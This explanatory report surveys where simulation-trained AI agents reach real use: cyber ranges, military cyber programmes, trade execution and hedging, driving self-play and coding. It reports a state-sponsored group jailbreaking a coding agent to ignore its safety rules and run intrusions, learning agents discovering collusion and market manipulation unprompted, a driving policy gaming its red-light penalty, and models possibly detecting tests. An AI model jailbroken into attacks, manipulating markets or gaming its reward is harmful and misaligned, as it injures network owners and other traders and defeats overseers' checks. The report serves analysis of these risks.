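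Extra practice can also help, though the evidence is indirect. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of the model Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a range that no model had completed before. The model had evidently improved, but the result doesn't show whether practice in ranges was responsible. Computing power during the test also matters. In April the institute found that the model's results kept improving up to the test's limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

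Reinforcement learning does not always help either. In a preliminary experiment, Barnes trained a small language model on the simulated incidents and found that it "learned to act less frequently but not more accurately". The trained model still made at least one wrong intervention in 70% of incidents and dealt with fewer than half of the real threats.

### Range results from April to December 2026

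The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has experts build its ranges from hosts, services and vulnerabilities. The two it used in spring 2026 were small networks with no active defenders. The agent started with access to the network and was not penalized for setting off alerts.

One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system. The institute later built "Zero Energy", which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The results were:

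| Reported | Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | First model to complete it |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | Not completed |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
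| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No successes |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | All 12 runs |

The differences between models in May could easily be due to chance, since each model had only ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier figure of 2 successes in 10 for GPT-5.5. The failure on Cooling Tower in April is also weak evidence about industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

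December's results are much clearer. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which implies, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 78% under the same conditions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated technical fault. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the models worked without human help and found routes that the designers had not planned, so they could not have copied a known solution.

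The conditions still favoured the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching, and a mistake in setting up the range gave the agents a head start. An agent that takes five hours and sets off alarms might do much worse against defenders who respond. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risks, offers some support for this. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of Irregular's network attack tasks, but in only 52% of tasks that involved evading detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Astra also failed against the fully hardened targets.

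A hardened system is one whose owners have fixed known flaws and removed unnecessary access. OpenAI treats a model as a "Critical" cyber risk if, among other things, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy seems closer to that standard than the earlier ranges, though Irregular's result suggests that models may still be unable to breach the best-defended systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

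### Cyber agents in real use

By late 2026 some cyber agents were doing real work, mostly under human supervision:

| Agents or programme | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| US Army Cyber Command's Task Force Lexington | Defending and searching the Army's own network | Supervised operational use |
| US Army's Project Griffin | Responding to intrusions | Choosing suppliers in October |
| US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE | Mainly attack | Planned |
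| Claude Code, misused by a Chinese state-sponsored group | Espionage | Operational use with limited supervision |
| Claude Code, misused by a criminal | Theft and extortion | Supervised operational use |

Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* reports that about ten people build its AI agents and train each one for a particular job. According to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), the agents work first in a sandbox, an isolated practice environment, and later in the Army's real network. People check each agent's work and retrain it before it moves on to the next task.

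This resembles the predicted path from simulation to real use. But "training" in a sandbox could mean reinforcement learning, or just testing a commercial language model and rewriting its instructions. Only reinforcement learning would make the agents simulation-trained. Supervision was strict at first. In August the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* that the Army had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf". By October he was also describing how to reduce the restrictions gradually.

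Project Griffin is meant to provide more agents for cyber defense. An Army adviser told a conference in Augusta that the agents would respond to intrusions alongside a human operator, and perhaps autonomously in the future, DefenseScoop reported. The Army was still choosing suppliers even though some companies had recently disclosed that agents in their exercises had reached real systems.

ECHOTRIBBLE would go further. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), an Intercept investigation, reports from internal documents that the programme is "primarily focused" on offensive missions, in which agents would find their own way through an adversary's systems and disable or delete targets. A public description quoted in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the tool must work with "minimal human oversight".

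The Army received 65 proposals and chose one on 8 October. Slides from June scheduled the prototype's delivery for around 23 November, about six months after work was due to start. There was still no contract in October, so six months of work would last until at least April 2027. For now ECHOTRIBBLE shows what the Army wants, but it has not reached even the first stage of use.

Cyber Command, which directs US military cyber operations, also wants to spend far more on AI. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) reports that the command's request for a dedicated AI programme rose from $5 million for fiscal year 2026 to $138 million for 2027. The money would help pay for analysing malware, planning operations and giving staff access to language models, among other things. Much of this would help human operators rather than replace them.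 The command expects the figure to fall to $124 million in 2028 and about $50 million in each of the two years after that.

Budget documents justify the request partly by citing China's investment in AI, as the premise about rivals would predict. A shortage of skilled people is another reason to automate their work, and it would apply even without a rival. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber chief, said in September that requests for cyber operations far exceeded what its forces could carry out (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*).

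The clearest documented offensive uses came from people who needed nobody's approval. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reports that in November 2025 Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of "jailbreaking" Claude Code, the company's programming agent, by getting it to ignore its safety rules. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the work in a campaign against roughly thirty organisations, while people stepped in at a few important decisions. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal who used the same product to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which can observe how customers use the agent but has an interest in how the public understands such cases.

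These cases show that agents reached real use early in cyber attacks, but they are weaker evidence that simulation was the reason. The attackers used a product made for programmers and didn't build a simulator or train their own agent. Programming, like cyber attack, produces results that a computer can check.

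## Trading: a clear score and a market that answers back

Trading firms use learning programs for three tasks. The first is execution, in which a broker has to fill a client's order at a good price, such as a pension fund's order to sell 100,000 shares by the end of the day. The second is hedging, in which a bank that has sold a risky contract trades other assets to offset its possible losses. The third is predicting which way prices will go.

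Reinforcement learning suits execution and hedging better than prediction. A program executing an order makes a series of decisions, and each one changes what is left to do. Its reward is the price it gets, and it can get a good price without knowing where the market is heading. A forecast turns out right or wrong whatever the forecaster does next. Past prices contain the correct answers, so developers can train a forecasting program on them directly, without a simulator.

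Execution also gives faster feedback. It can take four years of profits to tell a good trading strategy from a lucky one. But suppose a new execution program saves 3 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per order, and luck typically moves the cost of an order by 50. On the same two-standard-error test, about 1,100 orders are enough to tell the saving from luck, and a large broker can collect that many quickly.

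A forecast can also stop working once people trade on it. In FIA's *Exploring data with AI* (2018), the fund manager Ernest Chan contrasts markets with chess: "If you beat someone, that person won’t trade the same next time."

### Learning to sell shares

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A seller can accept the best bids immediately, but this uses them up and leaves only lower ones. The seller can instead ask for a higher price and wait for a buyer, who may never come.

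Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns ran the first large test of reinforcement learning on trade execution in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution* (2006). They used 18 months of order records for Amazon, Qualcomm and Nvidia shares, and kept the last six months for testing. The agent had to trade 5,000 or 10,000 shares within two or eight minutes. At regular intervals it observed how much time and how many shares it had left, then chose a new price for all the remaining shares. At the deadline it had to trade any shares it had left at whatever price it could get.

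The algorithm learned backwards from the deadline. The agent has no choice at that point, so the cost of each possible leftover amount is easy to calculate. The algorithm then used those costs to find the best price one step earlier, then two steps earlier, and so on back to the start.

The researchers compared the agent with a simpler strategy that picks one good price, waits, and trades any remaining shares at the deadline. Given only the time and shares left, the agent cut costs by 27–36%. Adding three measures of market conditions cut them by about another 13%. A fourth measure, the imbalance between offers to buy and offers to sell, predicted future costs but improved results by only 0.13%, because the best price to ask was the same whatever the imbalance.

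### What banks have put into use

JPMorgan and the Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) have both described execution systems that learned partly in simulation:

| System | Task | Training | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's LOXM | Large share orders | Real and simulated trades, with simulated effects on prices | In use from 2017 |
| JPMorgan's DNA | Currency orders | Simulated data and reinforcement learning | Launched in 2019, later withdrawn |
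| RBC's Aiden | Share orders | A simulated market based on past trading, in which several agents compete | In use |

Aiden, RBC's agent for executing orders, is the clearest case. *Aiden reinforcement learning for order execution*, from the bank's AI laboratory, RBC Borealis, says the agent observes several hundred features of the market and of its own recent behaviour, then chooses how aggressively to trade. A separate program turns that choice into orders. An RBC executive confirmed in FX Algo News' *Innovation, internalisation and insights* in May 2026 that the bank's share-trading business was using deep reinforcement learning in live trading.

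On the four-stage scale, this is supervised operational use. People can stop the program, but it places orders too often for anyone to approve each one.

The record in currencies is less encouraging. Markets Media reported that JPMorgan's DNA used simulated market conditions to choose how to place orders, and reinforcement learning to assess those choices. The bank later replaced it with simpler models that were easier to explain to clients, according to Risk.net's *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos*. According to *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*, RBC planned to extend Aiden's method to currencies. But in 2026 an RBC executive said its currency algorithms used probability estimates instead, and called regulatory compliance a significant hurdle for AI.

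Even an execution agent's score has a loophole. RBC rewards Aiden for beating a benchmark such as the volume-weighted average price, which is the average price of all trades in the period. The agent's own trades are part of that average. If they make up a share f of the volume, the agent's measured shortfall when buying is

(1 − f) × (its own average price − everyone else's average price)

If the agent pays 10 cents a share more than everyone else and accounts for 40% of the volume, its measured shortfall is only 6 cents. If it did all the buying, its measured shortfall would be zero however much it paid. Comparing its price with the market price just before the order began avoids this problem, but adds more noise from price movements the agent didn't cause.

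Regulators' evidence covers more firms but is less specific about training. In its February 2026 *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, described professional trading without algorithms as an exception. But most trading algorithms may follow rules that people wrote. The Dutch regulator, AFM, surveyed 323 institutions for *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026) and found that 53% used AI or intended to within a year. Firms trading with their own money used it partly to forecast prices. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) reports that machine learning is widespread in algorithmic trading, but that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not. None of these findings gives the share of agents that learned in simulation.

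### Hedging with simulated prices

An option gives its buyer the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Suppose a bank has sold options on 10,000 shares, and each $1 rise in the share price would cost it $5,000. It can cancel that risk by holding 5,000 shares. If the share price rises and the bank now stands to lose $6,000 for each further $1 rise, it needs to buy 1,000 more shares. If the price falls back the next day, it has to sell them again. At a trading cost of 2 cents a share, buying and selling them costs $40. The standard textbook formula assumes that such trades are free, so following it means trading constantly.

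Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Hedging*, trained a neural network to weigh the risk against the cost. A simulator generates many possible paths for the share price, and the network chooses how many shares to hold at each step. The bank's loss on one path, leaving out what it charged for the options, is

L = Z − Σ δ_k (S_{k+1} − S_k) + C

where Z is what the bank owes the option holders, δ_k is the number of shares it holds at step k, S_k is the share price, and C is the total cost of trading. Training adjusts the network to minimise a chosen measure of risk over all the paths, such as the average of the worst 5% of losses.

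*Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines whether the method counts as reinforcement learning. If the bank's trades don't move prices, a program can use a formula to calculate how a small change in each holding would change the loss, so it doesn't need trial and error. This makes training much more efficient. With either method, the network learns from simulated prices.

Buehler and colleagues' network beat the textbook solution in an artificial market where volatility varied at random. But the network's skill depends on that market. *Adversarial Deep Hedging* (2023) cites an argument that relying on one price simulator can lead to poor performance. The researchers who made this argument trained and tested an agent directly on recorded S&P 500 option prices, and *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) closely follows their method. Recorded prices are reasonable training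 data for a hedger whose trades are too small to affect the market, so the simulator may prove unnecessary. None of these experiments put an agent in charge of a bank's real positions.

### Why replaying old prices misleads

The simplest trading simulator is a recording of past prices. Its main flaw is that the agent's trades don't change the recorded prices, whereas real sales push prices down, an effect traders call market impact.

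For example, suppose a broker sells 100,000 shares in ten equal slices, and each slice lowers all later prices by half a cent. The first slice sells at the recorded price, the second at half a cent less, and the tenth at 4.5 cents less. The average loss is

0.5 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) / 10 = 2.25 cents a share

or $2,250 in total, and a replay misses all of it. A strategy that appears to make 1 cent a share in the replay would really lose 1.25 cents.

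An agent trained on the replay can also learn to trade at the wrong speed. Suppose prices recover fully if the broker waits an hour between slices, but not at all if the broker waits only a minute. Selling slowly would then avoid the $2,250 loss but expose the broker to other price movements for longer. The replay includes that exposure but not the loss from selling quickly, so a risk-averse agent will learn to sell too fast.

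Economists usually express this trade-off as minimising E + λV, where E is the expected cost of trading, V is its variance, and λ is how much the trader dislikes risk. A replay gets E wrong because it leaves out market impact.

Nevmyvaka and colleagues knew about this problem. During training, they assumed that the agent's orders had no effect on the later order book, which let them reuse the same data many times. During testing, they kept the effects of the agent's trades in the simulated book, and the agent still did well. But the other traders' orders came from the historical record, so nobody could respond to the agent by withdrawing an offer or trading ahead of it.

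### Artificial traders

Developers can add a formula for market impact to the simulator. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) uses one in which impact grows with the square root of the amount traded, so quadrupling an order doubles its impact. The impact then fades. The best agent's average cost on 4,900 simulated orders was 2.13 basis points, compared with 5.23 for a standard schedule. On $21 billion of trades, that difference would save about $6.5 million.

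That saving is only as reliable as the formula. The only accuracy figure the paper reports is that the formula explained more than 2% of the variation in new data. A low figure is normal, since most price changes have nothing to do with any one order, and a formula can be right on average and still explain little of the variation. But the agent was trained and tested with the same formula, so the test couldn't reveal errors in the formula.

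More ambitious simulators contain artificial traders that respond to the agent. Hafsi and Vittori (2024), in *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in one called ABIDES to avoid the limitations of historical data. Olby, Bacalum and colleagues (2025), in *Right Place, Right Time*, describe another, made by their employer Simudyne. Some of its traders buy when an asset's price seems low compared with its value, some follow trends, and some trade at random. Others act as market makers, which continually offer both to buy and to sell.

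This simulator can measure an agent's market impact, which no one can observe in a real market. Olby and colleagues run the same day twice with the same random numbers, once with the agent's orders and once without, and the difference in price is the agent's impact.

The simulator was fitted to two days of trading in Hong Kong stock-index futures in September 2023. One setting was six times as large on the first day as on the second, though the settings for market impact hardly changed. Two days of data are too few to show whether the market-impact settings would also hold in a crisis.

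Olby and colleagues chose settings that reproduced statistical patterns such as the size of price changes and the gap between buying and selling prices. Many different groups of traders could produce the same patterns on an ordinary day but respond quite differently to an unusually large order. The artificial traders also follow fixed rules and don't learn as real traders do. AFM warns that adaptive algorithms may learn to recognise large orders and trade ahead of them. Aiden's competing agents might learn such tactics, but in self-play they face only the opponents that training happens to produce.

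One objection is that trading may not be well suited to simulation-trained agents. The financial incentive to use agents is enormous, but firms have limited ability to simulate other traders, so they may train agents on real market data instead. Agents would then be trading largely because of the incentive rather than because of simulation.

One reply is that firms will have little data on their rivals' newest agents, so they'll need some simulation to prepare for them. Learning only from live trading is also slow, and Matt Taylor, an early employee of RBC's AI laboratory, warns in his slides that training with real-world costs may take too long to be useful because conditions keep changing. Trading firms can still practise live much more cheaply than air forces can, because a bad trade in 100 shares costs far less than a crashed aircraft. But an agent learns little from small trades about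 the impact of large ones, and this is where a simulator seems most useful.

### Agents that learn to collude

Two firms that agree to keep prices high are breaking the law in most countries. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether learning programs would reach the same result without an agreement. Each of two simulated firms set its price with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table of values Q(s, a), its estimate of the long-run profit from choosing action a in situation s. After each round it updates one entry:

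new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [profit + g × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is the weight on new experience, g is the discount factor, and the last term is the value of the best action in the next situation, s′. The firms could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last price each had charged, so each table covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries.

The researchers measured collusion on a scale where 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits. The firms typically reached 70–90%. In one setting, two firms reached 85%, three reached 64% and four reached 56%.

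To check whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to learn how to compete, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price too, and over the next few rounds both returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish price cuts, which is how human cartels keep their members in line.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, ran a similar experiment in a simulated financial market. Q-learning agents traded an asset using private information about its value. The other participants were a market maker, traders who acted at random, and long-term investors who ignored such information.

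Here collusion means trading less. In a simplified example, two traders know that a share is worth $1 more than its price. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by 1 cent, and both pay the final price.

| | Each trader buys | Price rises by | Each trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 33,333 shares | 66.7 cents | $11,111 |
| Colluding | 25,000 shares | 50 cents | $12,500 |

If one trader holds back and the other buys 37,500 shares, the second makes $14,063, or $1,563 more than by colluding. If both then go back to competing, the second trader makes $1,389 less per round than it would by colluding, so after two rounds it has lost more than it gained by cheating. Collusion leaves everyone else worse off because the price moves only half of the way to the share's true value instead of two thirds.

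Dou and colleagues' agents earned more than competitive profits without communicating. Goldstein, one of the three researchers, explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026) that this happened in two ways. When there was little random trading, agents held back because they had learned that trading aggressively could push the price past a threshold and trigger retaliation. When there was a lot of random trading, they gave up on aggressive trading after some bad luck and didn't return to it. A Q-learning agent that overestimates an action's value corrects the error by repeating the action, but if it underestimates the value, it may stop taking the action and never correct the error. At intermediate levels of random trading, the agents didn't collude.

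### Learned manipulation

Goldstein also summarises an experiment in which agents that could anticipate events and plan ahead traded alongside investors who follow price trends. When the asset's value rose, the agents bought enough to push the price above that value. The trend followers then bought too, and the agents sold at a profit. The agents coordinated this without communicating.

*Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) used a different learning method, a genetic algorithm, which generates many strategies, keeps the most profitable and varies them. The program traded in an artificial market and found that manipulating prices was its best strategy, although its designer had not told it to do so.

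A program that practises only on recorded prices can't learn to manipulate the market, because nobody in the recording responds to its orders. Adding artificial traders makes the simulator more realistic, but it also lets the program profit from manipulation, so the designers have to forbid or penalise it. AFM gives the example of spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead others about supply or demand. An algorithm that has to sell may learn that placing buy orders first raises the price.

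These experiments show that ordinary learning methods can find such strategies, but not that any real trading firm's agent has done so. In a May 2024 Bank of England speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall warned that the incentives of "deep trading agents" could diverge from the public good. He described this as a future risk, not something he was observing in the market.

### Would real agents collude?

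Bloomberg columnist Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". Colluding means making a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say their agents had no agreement, communication or intent. He's right about the usual meaning, but other investors get a worse price either way. Goldstein instead concludes from the same fact that regulators who look only for communication or intent would miss the harm.

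Critics also object that training takes a long time. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed between about 400,000 and several million rounds. A shop that changed its price once a day would need more than a thousand years to complete 400,000 rounds. A trading program that acted once a second would need about 17 trading days, so the objection is much weaker in finance. Firms can also train agents in simulation before using them.

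Two firms, however, would normally train their agents separately in simulation, and the agents would meet only in the real market. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) paired pricing programs that had learned to collude with different partners. Collusion consistently broke down because each program had overfitted to its training partner. Restricting the strategies available to the programs made collusion more durable. The risk of collusion could therefore be greater among firms that buy similar software or train in the same commercial simulator.

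Language models may need neither long training nor a shared simulator. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that language-model agents setting prices in a simulated market quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Such agents have already learned a good deal about pricing from their training text.

Goldstein argues that experiments with AI agents carry over to real markets better than experiments with people, because the agents can't detect whether they are in a laboratory. This is true of a Q-learning table, but a language model may detect that it is being tested. The argument also doesn't address the more basic worry that a real market contains different opponents.

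### Fast losses and the controls that followed

The worst known failures of automated trading involved conventional programs that did not learn. On 6 May 2010, according to a joint report by the US regulators SEC and CFTC, a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders began passing contracts rapidly back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The market plunged, then mostly recovered within minutes.

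The designers had used volume to measure how much the market could absorb, but volume stopped reflecting this when they most needed it to. Other researchers blame the program less. A London trader later pleaded guilty to spoofing in the same market, including on that day.

Knight Capital's failure was simpler. The American broker had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. On 1 August 2012, orders sent to the eighth activated an old function that the firm had stopped using years earlier. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million.

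After the 2010 crash, US exchanges introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares and later limits on how far a price could move. The SEC also required brokers to check orders before sending them to an exchange. That rule was already in force when Knight failed but did not prevent the failure, and Knight became the first firm the SEC penalised under it.

European regulators have found similar weaknesses. ESMA reviewed firms' pre-trade controls after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets and found that most firms had them, but that they were not always robust. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed trading firms in 2025, and Grant Thornton's *Firms urged to act as FCA review reveals shortfalls in algo trading controls* reports that simulation testing remained underdeveloped across much of the industry.

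ESMA's most relevant suggestion for learning agents is that firms consider testing an algorithm again after retraining it. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. Firms must also check that their systems can handle twice their recent peak volume, a test that might catch a system that overloads but not one that has learned to mislead other traders.

Pre-trade checks have the same limitation. They can block an order that is too large or too far from the market price, so they might have stopped Knight's losses much sooner. They would not stop the colluding traders in the example above, who buy fewer shares than honest competitors would. A regulator would have to compare several firms' trading over time to find that kind of behaviour. AFM therefore recommends monitoring how learning algorithms behave in live markets, and keeping records of each retraining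 and each change to an algorithm's objective.

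## Whether these fields really come first

Chatbots reached mass use without a simulator or an opponent. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by a common estimate 100 million people used it in January 2023. The model behind it first learned to write from human text. People then ranked samples of its answers, and OpenAI trained a second network to predict the rankings and used its predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning. This improved the most popular AI product of its time, although nobody had a test for whether an answer was good.

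Chatbots refute the claim if it is about AI in general. But among agents that learned much of their skill in simulation, those that face a rival might still reach real use first. Several fields with good simulators and no rival to beat offer a fair test of this narrower claim.

### Controllers with nothing to beat

Loon, a sister company of Google that provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere, was using a policy trained in simulation in its fleet by the end of 2020, two years before trained agents first flew the X-62A. The balloons had no engines, but they could stay near customers by rising or sinking to heights where the wind blew in a different direction. Researchers at Loon and Google trained the policy to do this in a simulator based on past weather records, and added random errors to the winds because real forecasts are unreliable. Loon tested the policy for 39 days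 over the Pacific Ocean.

In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported that a policy trained in simulation had controlled the plasma in a fusion reactor. The policy set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second and held the plasma in a series of chosen shapes. During training, the researchers steered the policy away from conditions where they knew the simulator was inaccurate.

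Legged robots followed a similar path. In 2019 researchers at ETH Zurich measured how the motors of a four-legged robot responded to commands, built those measurements into a simulator, and trained a policy in it. With that policy, the real robot ran faster than before and could get up after a fall. By 2024 Boston Dynamics was shipping walking software for its robot Spot that combined a learned policy with a conventional controller.

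None of these agents had a rival, so a rival isn't necessary. It may even be a disadvantage, because a rival can change its behaviour to defeat a policy, which makes the simulator less accurate. A simulator of wind and gravity that was accurate last year is probably still accurate.

### Coding agents

Programming has a goal that can be scored and a nearly perfect simulator. A developer can copy a software project into an isolated container, give the agent a bug to fix, and score the fix by running the project's own tests. The copy behaves just like the original, and the developer can run thousands of copies at once. OpenAI said it trained codex-1, the model behind the coding agent it released in May 2025, by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks in many such environments.

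By then several companies were selling coding agents, and programmers could read an agent's changes before accepting them. Mistakes at that point often do little harm, because a programmer can reject the change or restore the earlier version.

Coding also complicates the case that cyber operations come first. Claude Code, which intruders misused in 2025, was built for programming, a field without an opponent.

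Simulation explains only part of this, because coding agents also learned from code that people had written. GitHub had offered an AI assistant trained on such code since 2021, which completed lines of code.

### Driving among strangers

A computer can readily score only part of driving. It can detect a collision or a driver running a red light, but courtesy is harder to score, as is how long to wait before edging past a badly parked van. Driving simulators are fast and cheap, and there are many recordings of human drivers.

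In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple without any of those recordings. Their simulator, Gigaflow, put up to 150 road users on a map, all controlled by one policy. Each road user had its own mixture of rewards for reaching its destination, staying in lane, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights, so some drove cautiously and a few would drive against the traffic. The policy drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one computer with eight processors. At the reported cost of less than $5 per million km, the whole run cost less than $8,000.

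The Gigaflow policy beat specialised programs on three driving benchmarks, and in simulation it averaged 3 million km between incidents. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites a rate for American drivers of one police-reported crash every 800,000 km. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the policy drove among copies of itself and many minor collisions between human drivers go unreported.

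Even the benchmarks use different standards for good driving. One penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. Another doesn't count red-light violations and rewards progress, so running a red light can raise the score.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* points out that most of self-play's successes have come in variants of zero-sum games, and that driving probably isn't one. For example, suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. Each earns 1 point if both keep right or both keep left, and each loses 1 point if they choose differently and crash. Self-play could produce a policy that always keeps left, which would earn 1 point every time against copies of itself but crash every time among people who keep right. The designers could not have detected this problem from the policy's simulated score.

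An optimal policy for a two-player zero-sum game can't fail in this way. On average, it does at least as well against any opponent, however unusual, as it would against an optimal one. This makes self-play well suited to duels, regardless of how eager anyone is to use the result. But the guarantee holds only for optimal play, and KataGo's defeats show that a superhuman program can be far from optimal.

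Driving researchers have run into the problem of conventions. *SPACeR* (2025) calls divergence from human behaviour one of the main challenges in putting self-play policies on real roads. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce "effective but alien driving conventions". As their title suggests, a little human data helps.

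Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a system like Gigaflow's for a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained two policies on a map of the city, and both scored about 30 out of 100 on a standard set of simulated test routes, where Gigaflow scored 93. Their policies had much less practice (57 and 630 simulated years, against Gigaflow's 9,500), which may explain a good part of the difference, but the researchers also traced some failures to the reward.

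In their simulator, a red light was a coloured line across the lane entering a junction, and a car lost points for crossing it. One of the policies sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane and drove around the end of the line. This specification gaming accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. The other 84% arose because the test routes, unlike the training, penalise a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

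The researchers had set no penalty for ignoring a stop sign, because their map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs. The policy learned to stop only when another vehicle was approaching. In 62% of the 117 violations they reviewed, there was nobody to give way to, and in 14% the policy failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. Driving on would often have been right if only avoiding collisions mattered, but a human driver who did so would still have broken the law.

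Few policies trained purely in simulation have reached real roads. According to *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), most depend on information that a real vehicle lacks, such as a perfect overhead view of its surroundings. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains policies to work from camera images instead, and reports that their skill carries over to real-world images in benchmarks. The trucking company PlusAI says in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that it uses self-play to prepare its vehicles for rare and dangerous encounters.

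Robotaxis nevertheless became common by combining simulation with other methods. Alphabet's Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and served 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, about 357,000 a week, although the cars carried no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo's cars drive about 50 million driverless miles a quarter (El Español, 2026, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*), a distance Gigaflow can simulate in roughly 11 hours.

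Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains how the company trains its driving software. A model called the Critic finds poor driving in records of real journeys, and Waymo generates better alternatives as training data. The software also practises in a simulator by reinforcement learning. On the road, a separate layer checks each planned path. The company says that "no amount of simulation" can replicate what its cars encounter when they drive by themselves. It is unclear how much of the cars' skill came from simulation, particularly in 2020.

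### Comparing the fields

The table gives the earliest known dates. "Rival" here means an opponent in the task itself.

| Field | Scoreable goal | Cheap simulator | Rival | Human data | Who bears an error | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air combat | Yes, for a dogfight | Yes, but weaker at long range | Yes | Some | Pilots, both sides' forces, civilians | Simulation 2019; live test 2022 |
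| Cyber operations | Yes for attack, partly for defence | Yes for small networks; ranges cost more | Yes | Plenty | Owners and users of networks | Simulation by 2021; supervised use 2025 |
| Trade execution | Yes | Partly | Yes | Plenty | Clients and the firm | Simulation 2006; supervised use 2017 |
| Chatbots | No | No | No | Vast | Users | Supervised use 2022 |
| Coding | Yes, where tests are good | Yes | No | Vast | Developers and their customers | Supervised use by 2025 |
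| Balloons | Yes | Yes | No | Little | The operator | Live test and supervised use by 2020 |
| Fusion plasma | Yes | Yes | No | Little | The laboratory | Live test by 2022 |
| Legged robots | Yes | Yes | No | Little | Owners and bystanders | Live test by 2019; supervised use by 2024 |
| Driving, pure self-play | Partly | Yes | No | Plenty, but unused | Nobody yet | Simulation by 2025 |
| Driving, mixed training | Partly | Yes | No | Plenty | Passengers and strangers | Live test 2009; unsupervised use 2020 |
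| Command of a military campaign | No | No | Yes | Some | Troops and civilians | Simulation by 2021 |
| Placing children in care | No | No | No | Case files | The child | No known agent |

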